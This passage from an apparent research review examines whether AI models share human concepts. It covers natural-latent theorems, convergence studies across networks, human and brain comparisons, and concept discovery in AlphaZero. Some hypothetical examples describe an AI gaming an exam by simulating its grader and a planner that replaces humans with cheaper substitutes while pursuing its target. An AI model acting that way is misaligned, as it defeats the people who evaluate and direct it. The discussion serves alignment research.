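The central theorem is that any variable M satisfying mediation determines any variable R satisfying redundancy. Given any value of M, R has some chance *p* of being "heads". Since R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, each part indicates "heads" with chance *p*. The parts are independent given M, so both indicate "heads" with chance *p* × *p*. But they always agree, so that chance is also *p*. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so *p* must be 0 or 1, and M therefore determines R.

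With approximate conditions, the errors add up:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem in these terms. The proof splits the uncertainty about R given M into the part that knowing X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The part that would remain is at most H(R | X₁). The part that X₁ would remove is at most the information that X₁ and X₂ share beyond M, plus H(R | X₂).

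In the coin example, M is the bias and R is the majority in the first batch. The mediation error is 0. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, while the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. So someone who knows the bias has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives a looser bound of about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

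To apply the theorem to translation, suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different concepts. If Alice's concept is natural and Bob's concepts mediate between the two parts, then Bob's concepts determine Alice's. If both agents' concepts are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. For example, Alice could be a person with the concept of temperature and Bob an AI model. Temperature would then have to be recoverable from the model's variables, and we would know this without inspecting the model.

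Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice can't get this guarantee from a condition weaker than redundancy. Bob could use the whole of X₁ as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use the whole of X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's concept must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

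An older, looser definition of natural latents allows an agent that has seen one part to remain somewhat uncertain about the latent, provided that the other part adds little information. In the coin example, the first batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and the second adds only half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell call these looser latents stochastic and the strict ones deterministic. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data but give weaker guarantees of translation, so it would help to know that a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

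Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw. In August 2026 Lorell released a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked line by line by a computer. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other people, also using AI, cut this factor to 698 and then to 96, and extended the result to more than two observables. The best possible factor is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be around 2 to 5.

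The difference matters in practice. The bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits. But even a useless label that never changes has an error of only 3.9 bits, which is the information that the two batches share. A constant of 2 would guarantee an error of at most about 2 bits, which is better than the useless label.

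### Where the guarantee runs out

The most serious limitation is that Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to what they observe. A superhuman model presumably predicts some things better than people can, and those are the cases where unfamiliar concepts seem most likely. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter suggested that an approximate translation might still exist for any part of the world that a superintelligence predicts only slightly better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the theorems don't always hold when predictions differ slightly.

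Rare events can lead two agents to different concepts even when their predictions are nearly the same. Suppose Alice is certain that a camera will never show static, while Bob gives static a chance of 1 in 1,000. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by only 0.0014 bits. But an image of static with 10,000 random black or white pixels contains 10,000 bits of uncertainty, so the possibility of static adds 10 bits to Bob's average uncertainty. A concept that depended on those pixels could have no error by Alice's probabilities and a large one by Bob's. A version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs tolerates small disagreements, but neither version helps much if the model predicts far better than people do. One commenter on Wentworth's work rejects the hypothesis because they expect that any world model with much lower prediction error than ours must use very different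 concepts.

The agents also have to divide the system into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and separation. Positions 2 and 7 have midpoint 4.5 and separation 5, while positions −7 and −2 have midpoint −4.5 and the same separation. Only the midpoint now reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strong reason to treat nearby patches of space as the parts. The critics weren't convinced, because it is also reasonable to track a centre of mass. The choice of parts is even less clear when the system is a body of text.

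Small average errors can be misleading too. A disaster that happens in one case out of 1,000 carries only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a translation that always omitted it would have an error of only that size, much less than the 0.058 bits in the coin example. Anyone who uses these bounds for safety has to measure errors on the rare cases separately.

Even a perfect guarantee would show only that the information is present, not that it is easy to extract. The product of two large primes determines the primes, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a model's variables could determine a human concept through a calculation too long to carry out. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in 2023, and Wentworth agreed. At the end of 2025, *The Plan* still listed the natural way to represent information as an open question.

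Some systems also have no natural latent, and it isn't obvious how the theory applies to mathematics. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, you can't tell from any one of them that there are three objects. This may be a problem with the formal definition rather than the hypothesis, since people everywhere seem able to learn to count. But AI systems are producing new results in mathematics, so a theory that covered it would be useful.

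Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that the theory had produced no major experiments after several years. Wentworth said that he was mainly trying to find the right theory quickly, and ran experiments when they helped with that. In the later discussion of *Natural Latents*, he warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models is probably very confused about it. The theorem is therefore a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it can't yet be used to check whether a particular model uses human concepts. Other researchers are trying different foundations. *Condensation* introduces a theory by Sam Eisenstat with similar goals and methods.

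### Yudkowsky's doubt, and an AI that thinks in quantum fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has described AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about the natural abstraction hypothesis. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. If the hypothesis failed badly, an AI system would have no faithful representation of what our words mean, so we couldn't reliably give it instructions. Interpretability researchers would find loose correlations that broke down in new situations, even with better tools.

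A system could be highly capable, and deal with people successfully, without using their concepts. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives the example of an AI that models the whole world using quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles. People exist in this model as patterns in the fields, but the AI reasons without a concept of a person. It could do well on an exam without considering what the questions mean, by simulating the grader as a physical object and writing whatever leads to a high mark.

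A commenter asked why this would matter if the AI always behaved as though it understood us. It would matter because that behaviour could fail when circumstances change. Suppose developers train the AI to predict a philosopher's judgements. It could succeed by predicting the sound waves in a certain part of the philosopher's room, or the contents of the computer memory that stores the text. Once the philosopher leaves or somebody reuses the memory, those predictions are no longer about philosophy. The training data would not have distinguished this AI from one that had learned what the philosopher believes.

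The theorem would still hold for such a system. A complete description of a gas fixes its temperature, so temperature is a function of the AI's variables. But that function could be long and hard to find. To tell the AI to improve a company, someone might have to specify "company" in terms of quantum fields.

Wentworth doesn't expect a strong AI to work by simulating every field, which would take an impossible amount of computation. Real systems have to summarise. A natural latent is the smallest variable that captures everything two parts of a system have in common, and Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use such variables because they have to summarise. This seems right, but a larger model has more capacity and can keep distinctions that people have to drop.

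Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is less sweeping than his earlier remark. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more differences in concepts about what to do, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people call some things easy to understand because thinking takes them effort. An AI might have no general idea of easiness and sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective. But he guesses that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether current training methods can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even one that translates well into the AI's concepts.

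Values might still be natural in a more limited sense. To predict people, an AI benefits from a compact model of what they want, so one commenter expects human values to appear among its variables. Wentworth is sympathetic to this kind of argument. He thinks "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that models people, but he wouldn't expect an AI to use it in its own thinking as a person would. A poker player can likewise understand what an opponent wants without wanting it. If this is right, researchers may be able to find human values inside a model, but finding them wouldn't show that the model shares them.

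### When finding the human concepts would be enough

Even if the hypothesis is true and researchers find every human concept inside a model, the theorem allows the model to have other concepts too, because a mediator must contain the natural latent but can also contain any amount of other information.

Carol's coin shows how this could look to a researcher. Suppose people only have the concepts "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", while a model tracks the coin's exact bias. A probe for "mostly heads" would work almost perfectly, but it would give the same reading for a bias of 0.6 as for a bias of 0.9. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.6 per cent for the first coin and 35 per cent for the second. If the model bet on the flips, its bets would make little sense to someone who knew only which side was more likely, even though the model had that concept and the probe detected it correctly.

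To translate in the other direction, from the model's concepts to ours, we would need the model's concept to be natural and our own concepts to mediate, which they often don't. Before people knew about germs, they could see that neighbours who used the same well fell ill together, but their concepts didn't account for it. An unexplained correlation like this is a clue that a concept is missing, but it can't show whether people could learn the missing concept.

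For some safety purposes, the human concepts would be enough anyway. The condition resembles mediation, in that given the model's human concepts, the rest of its internal state should add no information about the outcomes we care about. For example, if the SmartVault's operators could read its AI's honest prediction of whether the diamond will stay in the vault, they could reject every plan that loses it. They wouldn't need to understand the plan, even if it relied on facts about transistors that no person knows. This works only if somebody can solve the problem of eliciting what the AI knows, the AI predicts the loss, and people can describe the harm in their own terms.

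A model's concept must match ours much more closely to serve as its goal than to help us monitor ordinary plans. Wentworth and Lorell hope to find a good target among an AI's internal concepts and redirect its planning towards that target. This takes only one suitable concept, so it could work even if the model also has concepts unfamiliar to us. But a powerful planner searches for extreme ways to satisfy its target, including cases where its concept differs from ours. A concept of "human" that matched ours for everyone alive today could still include a substitute that needs fewer resources, and an AI told to keep humans around might replace us with it.

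Human concepts are least likely to be enough for an open-ended audit, in which researchers want to know whether a model will do anything dangerous in situations they haven't thought of. Researchers can't list all the outcomes, so they can't check that human concepts account for every outcome. In the coin example, an auditor would have to notice that the model bets differently on two coins that the probe describes the same way.

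## Measurements of how far models agree with each other and with people

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks trained separately should organise the world in similar ways. Nobody can yet apply the theorems about natural latents to a real model, but researchers have measured how closely different networks match in the way they arrange the same pictures and texts. They have also compared networks with people's judgements and reading times, and with recordings from monkeys' brains.

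### Comparing two networks by their neighbours

Neuron 12 in one network has no connection with neuron 12 in another, and the networks may not even have the same number of neurons. Researchers get around this by comparing how each network relates items to one another. They feed the same items to both networks and find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each, which are the *k* other items with the most similar activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

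score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here *n* is the number of items, and A(i) and B(i) are the nearest neighbours of item *i* in the two networks. The score is 1 if all the neighbours match. Unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1) by chance.

This works even for an image model and a language model, if the image model processes photographs and the language model processes their captions. For example, four photographs might show a Beetle from the front, a Mini from the side, a tabby asleep and a Siamese awake. If each car's nearest neighbour is the other car and each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat in both models, the score with *k* = 1 is 1.

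Four more photographs show a Beetle from the side, a Mini from the front, a tabby awake and a Siamese asleep. With these added, the image model might match photographs by pose, and the language model by make or breed. The table shows the nearest neighbours of the original four.

| Item | Among four items, both models | Among eight items, image model | Among eight items, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
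| Beetle, front | Mini, side | Mini, front | Beetle, side |
| Mini, side | Beetle, front | Beetle, side | Mini, front |
| Tabby, asleep | Siamese, awake | Siamese, asleep | Tabby, awake |
| Siamese, awake | Tabby, asleep | Tabby, awake | Siamese, asleep |

The score falls to 0, although neither model has changed. With *k* = 3, each car's neighbours are the other three cars and each cat's are the other three cats, so the score is 1 again. Both models separate cars from cats in the same way but differ on all finer distinctions.

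### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this score to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea that we perceive shadows of an ideal reality. They first compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did.

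They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, with *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the image models, even though it had trained only on text. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, and larger networks are more likely to find them. They also think networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

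The highest agreement was only about 0.16, so on average a picture and its caption had fewer than two of their ten neighbours in common. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found agreement scores of about 0.5 between two image models or two language models. An image model and a language model scored only 0.143 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, but more than 0.3 on cleaner captions. Poor captions therefore explain part of the low score, but models of different kinds still agree much less than models of the same kind.

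The agreement may also come from the training data rather than from the world, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about it. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, scored 0.184 against an image model. The best ordinary language model it was compared with has 72 billion parameters and scored 0.154, so the right data and training method can matter more than size. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so models could become more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

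### Does the agreement survive a correction for size?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used random numbers to show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Width can raise the score because many similarity measures pick up chance resemblances, which increase with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Depth can also raise it, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 30 layers, that means choosing the highest of 720 scores, some of which will be high by luck.

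Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this many times shows how high a score can get by chance. If the real pairing scores 0.40 and only 5 per cent of shuffled pairings exceed 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. One of their global measures, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the models didn't agree about how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, and call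 this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The loss of global convergence may partly come from the correction itself. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the chance level of CKA differs between layers, so the highest chance score may come from a different layer than the best real score. Subtracting that chance score can then remove too much. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

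*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question with another global measure. The measure joins all the items into a single tree, using the shortest possible links, and counts the links two models share. Agreement rose with model capability and survived the correction for size, but it weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Any such tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The tree therefore adds little to the neighbour score.

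### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A set of 1,024 pictures is sparse, so a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept *k* at 10 but drew the neighbours from up to 15 million items. Agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between two models of the same kind fell far less. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours, agreement between image and language models stayed stable.

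This happened with the cars and cats. Shi and colleagues note that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from testing finer distinctions. The fall still counts against the claim that the models share one representation, because a shared representation would have to include those fine distinctions too.

Missing detail in the captions explains only some of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues had Google's model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words, and found that agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Agreement between images and text was 83 to 92 per cent of that between image models on a measure that mostly reflects broad patterns, but only 51 to 58 per cent on one that ranks all the distances between items. A distinction that nobody has noticed is probably more likely to be fine than broad, so agreement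 about broad categories is weak evidence about whether models have such distinctions.

It is also unclear whether the agreement keeps growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones fell short of the trend among older ones, at least when ability was measured with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst and colleagues think that poor captions hid the trend. Using detailed captions written by people, they found that language models' agreement with an image model correlated with their scores on a test of general knowledge (0.66) and a science test (0.73). They found no significant correlation for mathematics, perhaps because mathematical ability depends less on knowledge that pictures can supply. If so, these comparisons can't reveal much about the concepts that models use in mathematics.

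### Do better models judge similarity as people do?

To compare a network with people, researchers often show three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. They find the two pictures whose activations in the network are most similar, and count the third as the network's choice. Given a lizard, a fern and a dog, most people would presumably pick the fern. A network that relies on colour and texture might pair the lizard with the fern and pick the dog. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

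*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger models recognised objects more accurately but were not consistently closer to people in the odd-one-out task. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found that when all three pictures came from broadly different categories, standard models matched people's choices 36 to 57 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 62 per cent of the time. When two pictures came from one category and the third from another, the models matched people's choices 70 to 94 per cent of the time.

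Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a model to imitate human judgements and used it to generate many artificial ones. After further training on these, all the models matched people on the broad comparisons 66 to 69 per cent of the time. They can exceed 62 per cent because the test compares them with the majority's choice, which is more consistent than individual people's choices.

The original mismatch therefore wasn't a sign of concepts that people lack. Before the extra training, one model placed lizards close to some plants because of their colour, texture or background. People have all of those concepts but give them less weight than the model did. The training also made the models more like one another and usually better at classifying new kinds of image from a single example. Human categories seem useful to these models, which partly supports the idea that the world favours those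 categories.

Larger language models are generally more like people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which larger language models came closer to people in tasks with triplets. *CogGym* (2026) compares the behaviour of models and people across many psychology experiments. Among models with public weights, the correlation between size and fit to human behaviour was 0.81 for text experiments, 0.73 for images and 0.81 for video. The models were least like people in physical reasoning. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) found that larger image generators tended to match people's sense of what looks natural more closely, but this didn't hold consistently for models that only analyse images.

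These results are evidence against the idea that models generally think less like people as they grow. But the experiments use tasks that people can do and answers that people gave. A model could match people on all of these tasks and still use unfamiliar concepts on harder problems.

### Brain recordings

Researchers can also test whether a network's activations predict the activity of neurons in a brain. They record neurons while a monkey looks at pictures, give the same pictures to the network, and fit a linear formula that converts activations into neural responses. Then they test the formula on new pictures. In the 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that monkeys use to recognise objects.

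The trend later reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), puts the turning point on one benchmark at around 70 per cent accuracy. A 2023 network with higher accuracy than people was no better at predicting the neurons' responses than a small network from 2019.

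Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that affected the networks' answers. The most accurate networks relied more on other things, such as background textures and watermarks. The researchers call the networks' strategies novel and often inscrutable. Using a watermark to identify an object is odd and would make a network harder to predict, but it isn't evidence of a superhuman concept, because people already know what a watermark is. When the networks were trained to rely on the parts that people had marked, they predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better, so the mismatch isn't an unavoidable result of high accuracy.

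Ready-made networks differ in their data, design and training, so it's hard to tell which of these caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions. They described the match with brains and with behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by two curves:

brain match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

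behaviour match = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The match with brains levels off at 0.48. The match with primates' behaviour, including which objects they confuse, keeps improving towards 1, but by this formula, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computing power.

Gokce and Schrimpf didn't include the networks that surpass people on ImageNet, so their results don't rule out a decline at that level. The results show that a model's behaviour can become more like a primate's while the match between its activations and the brain stays the same, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar concepts.

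### Why larger language models predict reading times worse

People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives the word after processing the preceding text. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If a model's probabilities are close to a reader's expectations, surprisal should predict how long the reader spends on each word.

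In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared 13 models from two families. The larger models were better at predicting the text but worse at predicting reading times. They particularly underestimated how long people spend on names. Suppose a sentence about Burkina Faso ends with the name of its capital, Ouagadougou. A large model might give the name a probability of 0.9, which is a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while a small one might give it a probability of 0.01, or 6.6 bits. Most readers would slow down at the name, as the small model's higher surprisal predicts.

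Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text. Memory also seems to matter when people read a text twice. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found that when a model still had the first reading in its context, its surprisal on the second was almost zero and no longer predicted people's reading times.

A model can become less like people just by remembering more, and knowing a fact such as the capital of Burkina Faso requires no unfamiliar concept. Reading times are good evidence that larger models' expectations differ from ours, but they can't show that the models understand the words differently.

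### Concepts that models might share with each other but not with us

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that people have the models' concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that no human concept describes. Suppose two image models both place the Beetle next to the sleeping tabby because of some regularity in the photographs that nobody has noticed. The neighbour score would count this as agreement, just as it would if both had grouped the cars together.

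The Platonic hypothesis even gives some reason to expect such cases. Huh and colleagues suggest that all strong models are alike, while weak models differ in their own ways. If people are the weaker learners in some field, strong models could become more like one another there and less like people. An AI explainer might then already have the concepts of the model it was explaining, but people would still have to learn them.

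A high score can also hide differences because it is an average over many items and depends on some parts of the activations more than others. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions accounted for most of the agreement between image and language models, although the language models' activations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. For most models, they could discard 60 per cent of the variation in the activations without lowering the score.

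Koepke and colleagues found that much of the difference between language models and image models is not noise, though some of it is. Using only the captions, language models from different families ordered pictures within a category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, while image models ordered them differently. The scores would be the same whether these fine distinctions were all familiar to people, like a car's make and pose, or some were new.

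## Experiments on a chess program stronger than any person

Agreement scores can't separate new distinctions from familiar ones, but researchers can try to extract a distinction from a network and test whether experts know it or can learn it. They have done this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero is unusually well suited to testing whether interpretability can explain concepts that people lack. Language models learn from human writing and image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so any human concepts inside them may be copies. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no human games. It also plays better than any person, so it could plausibly have such concepts. People can check its moves by playing them out, which is much easier than checking a new idea in medicine.

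AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and choose a move. The network learns to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games. AlphaZero is superhuman when the two parts work together, so some of its strength comes from the search.

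### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for more than 100 human chess concepts, using positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts included simple facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and judgements, such as how safe the king is. They took the judgements from the scoring formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the 20 layers of AlphaZero's network, and repeated this at many points during the network's million steps of training.

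For concepts that come in degrees, the score was the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Suppose the true values for four positions are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 3 and 6. The squared errors add up to 2, and the squared differences between the true values and their average add up to 20, so the score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

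Many human concepts were readable in AlphaZero. In the longer 2021 preprint of the same paper, the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation passed 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations from the number of pieces each side had. After about 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the values players usually give the pieces.

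The concepts AlphaZero shares with human players are good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in chess. AlphaZero had nobody to imitate, so the game itself must favour these concepts. But shared concepts don't always lead to the same choices. In one famous opening, experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two more runs gave the other reply nearly the same probability.

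### Concepts that became harder to read

Some concepts became harder to read as AlphaZero grew stronger. The score for Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training and later fell. Stockfish's measure of material, the value of each side's pieces adjusted for the position, became less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. AlphaZero was still improving around then. The version from 128,000 steps won 52 games and lost 8 against the version from 64,000 steps.

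This resembles the rise and fall in Olah's curve, but it could happen even if AlphaZero had only familiar concepts. Probes for specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the queen, worked well, and the number of pieces each side had was readable at every layer throughout training. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, or may store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read. The later layers may also discard some information once earlier layers have used it.

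The probes could never detect a few concepts, and many of these involved pawns. The probes were penalized for using many neurons, which probably made pawns harder to track because there are so many of them on the board.

Probe errors can also have an ordinary cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search deals with them separately, while AlphaZero's network seems to look ahead a little by itself.

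The list of human concepts also left much of the network unexplained. For most concepts, the scores stopped rising by about the tenth layer, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on the list. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into recurring patterns without using the list, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### Looking for a concept without a name

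Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched those later layers for concepts that people don't have, and reported the results in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint. Their diagram shows machine knowledge (M) and human knowledge (H) as overlapping sets, with these concepts in M − H, the part of M outside H. They also place new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge there, so an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas counts as superhuman knowledge.

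The researchers began with positions where a new concept seemed likely to matter. In the doctoral thesis *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) reports that they generated 1,308 games and compared two late versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points higher, a large difference at that level. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves and the stronger one evaluated the outcomes differently.

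In each position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the choice and that the network represents this concept as a direction *v*. They looked for the *v* that solves this problem:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| as small as possible, while keeping v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

*z⁺ₜ* is the activation after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z⁻ₜ* is the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the rejected one. Keeping the entries small pushes most of them to zero, so the direction uses few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version must rule that out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the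 two sides.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the minimum gap is 1:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) |
| After two moves | (3, 6, 1) | (4, 4, 2) |

The best direction is (0, 0.5, 0). It gives the chosen line scores of 2.5 and then 3, and the rejected line scores of 1.5 and then 2. The direction (0, 0, −1) also separates the lines, but the absolute values of its entries sum to 1 instead of 0.5.

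The real method compares the chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves. It also reverses the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. Nobody has to supply a word or a list of examples, so the method avoids the main weakness of searching with human concepts. But it could miss any concept that the network doesn't represent as a direction, and it tries to explain each plan with a single concept even though a plan may depend on several.

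Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The directions it found satisfied the inequalities for about 92 per cent of new examples of strategic themes and 76 per cent of those for Stockfish's concepts. Adding a theme's direction to AlphaZero's activations could also improve its moves on puzzles about that theme, so at least some of these directions affect its play.

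### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The search produced many candidates, some of which were familiar concepts or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether they could teach each candidate to a student network. They first found positions that fitted the candidate's direction. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the full version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

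In the reported cases, students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples had as much effect as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. No people took part, so the figure doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. The method returns a direction even when no single concept explains the plan, so many candidates may not have been concepts. Schut links the figure to the 20 per cent rule for choosing the student, so a different threshold would probably have given a different figure.

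The figure also doesn't show that concepts beyond human reach are rare, because this filter would have tended to remove any concept too hard to teach from examples, along with the familiar and useless candidates. Passing the filter doesn't prove that people can learn a concept, since the student has the same design as its teacher and has already learned some of the same chess.

To test whether the remaining concepts were new, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's. In layer 19, the activations spanned 7,857 independent directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, so at least 412 directions appeared in AlphaZero's sample but not in the human one. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't explain the difference.

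They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty would be 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they used in the rebuilding. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

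The novelty score measures what happens in games, which isn't quite the same as what people know. The score could count a plan as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely get a chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into puzzles whose correct answer was AlphaZero's move, and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without any teaching, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues taught the concepts entirely by example, whereas Hewitt and colleagues want new words for machine concepts.

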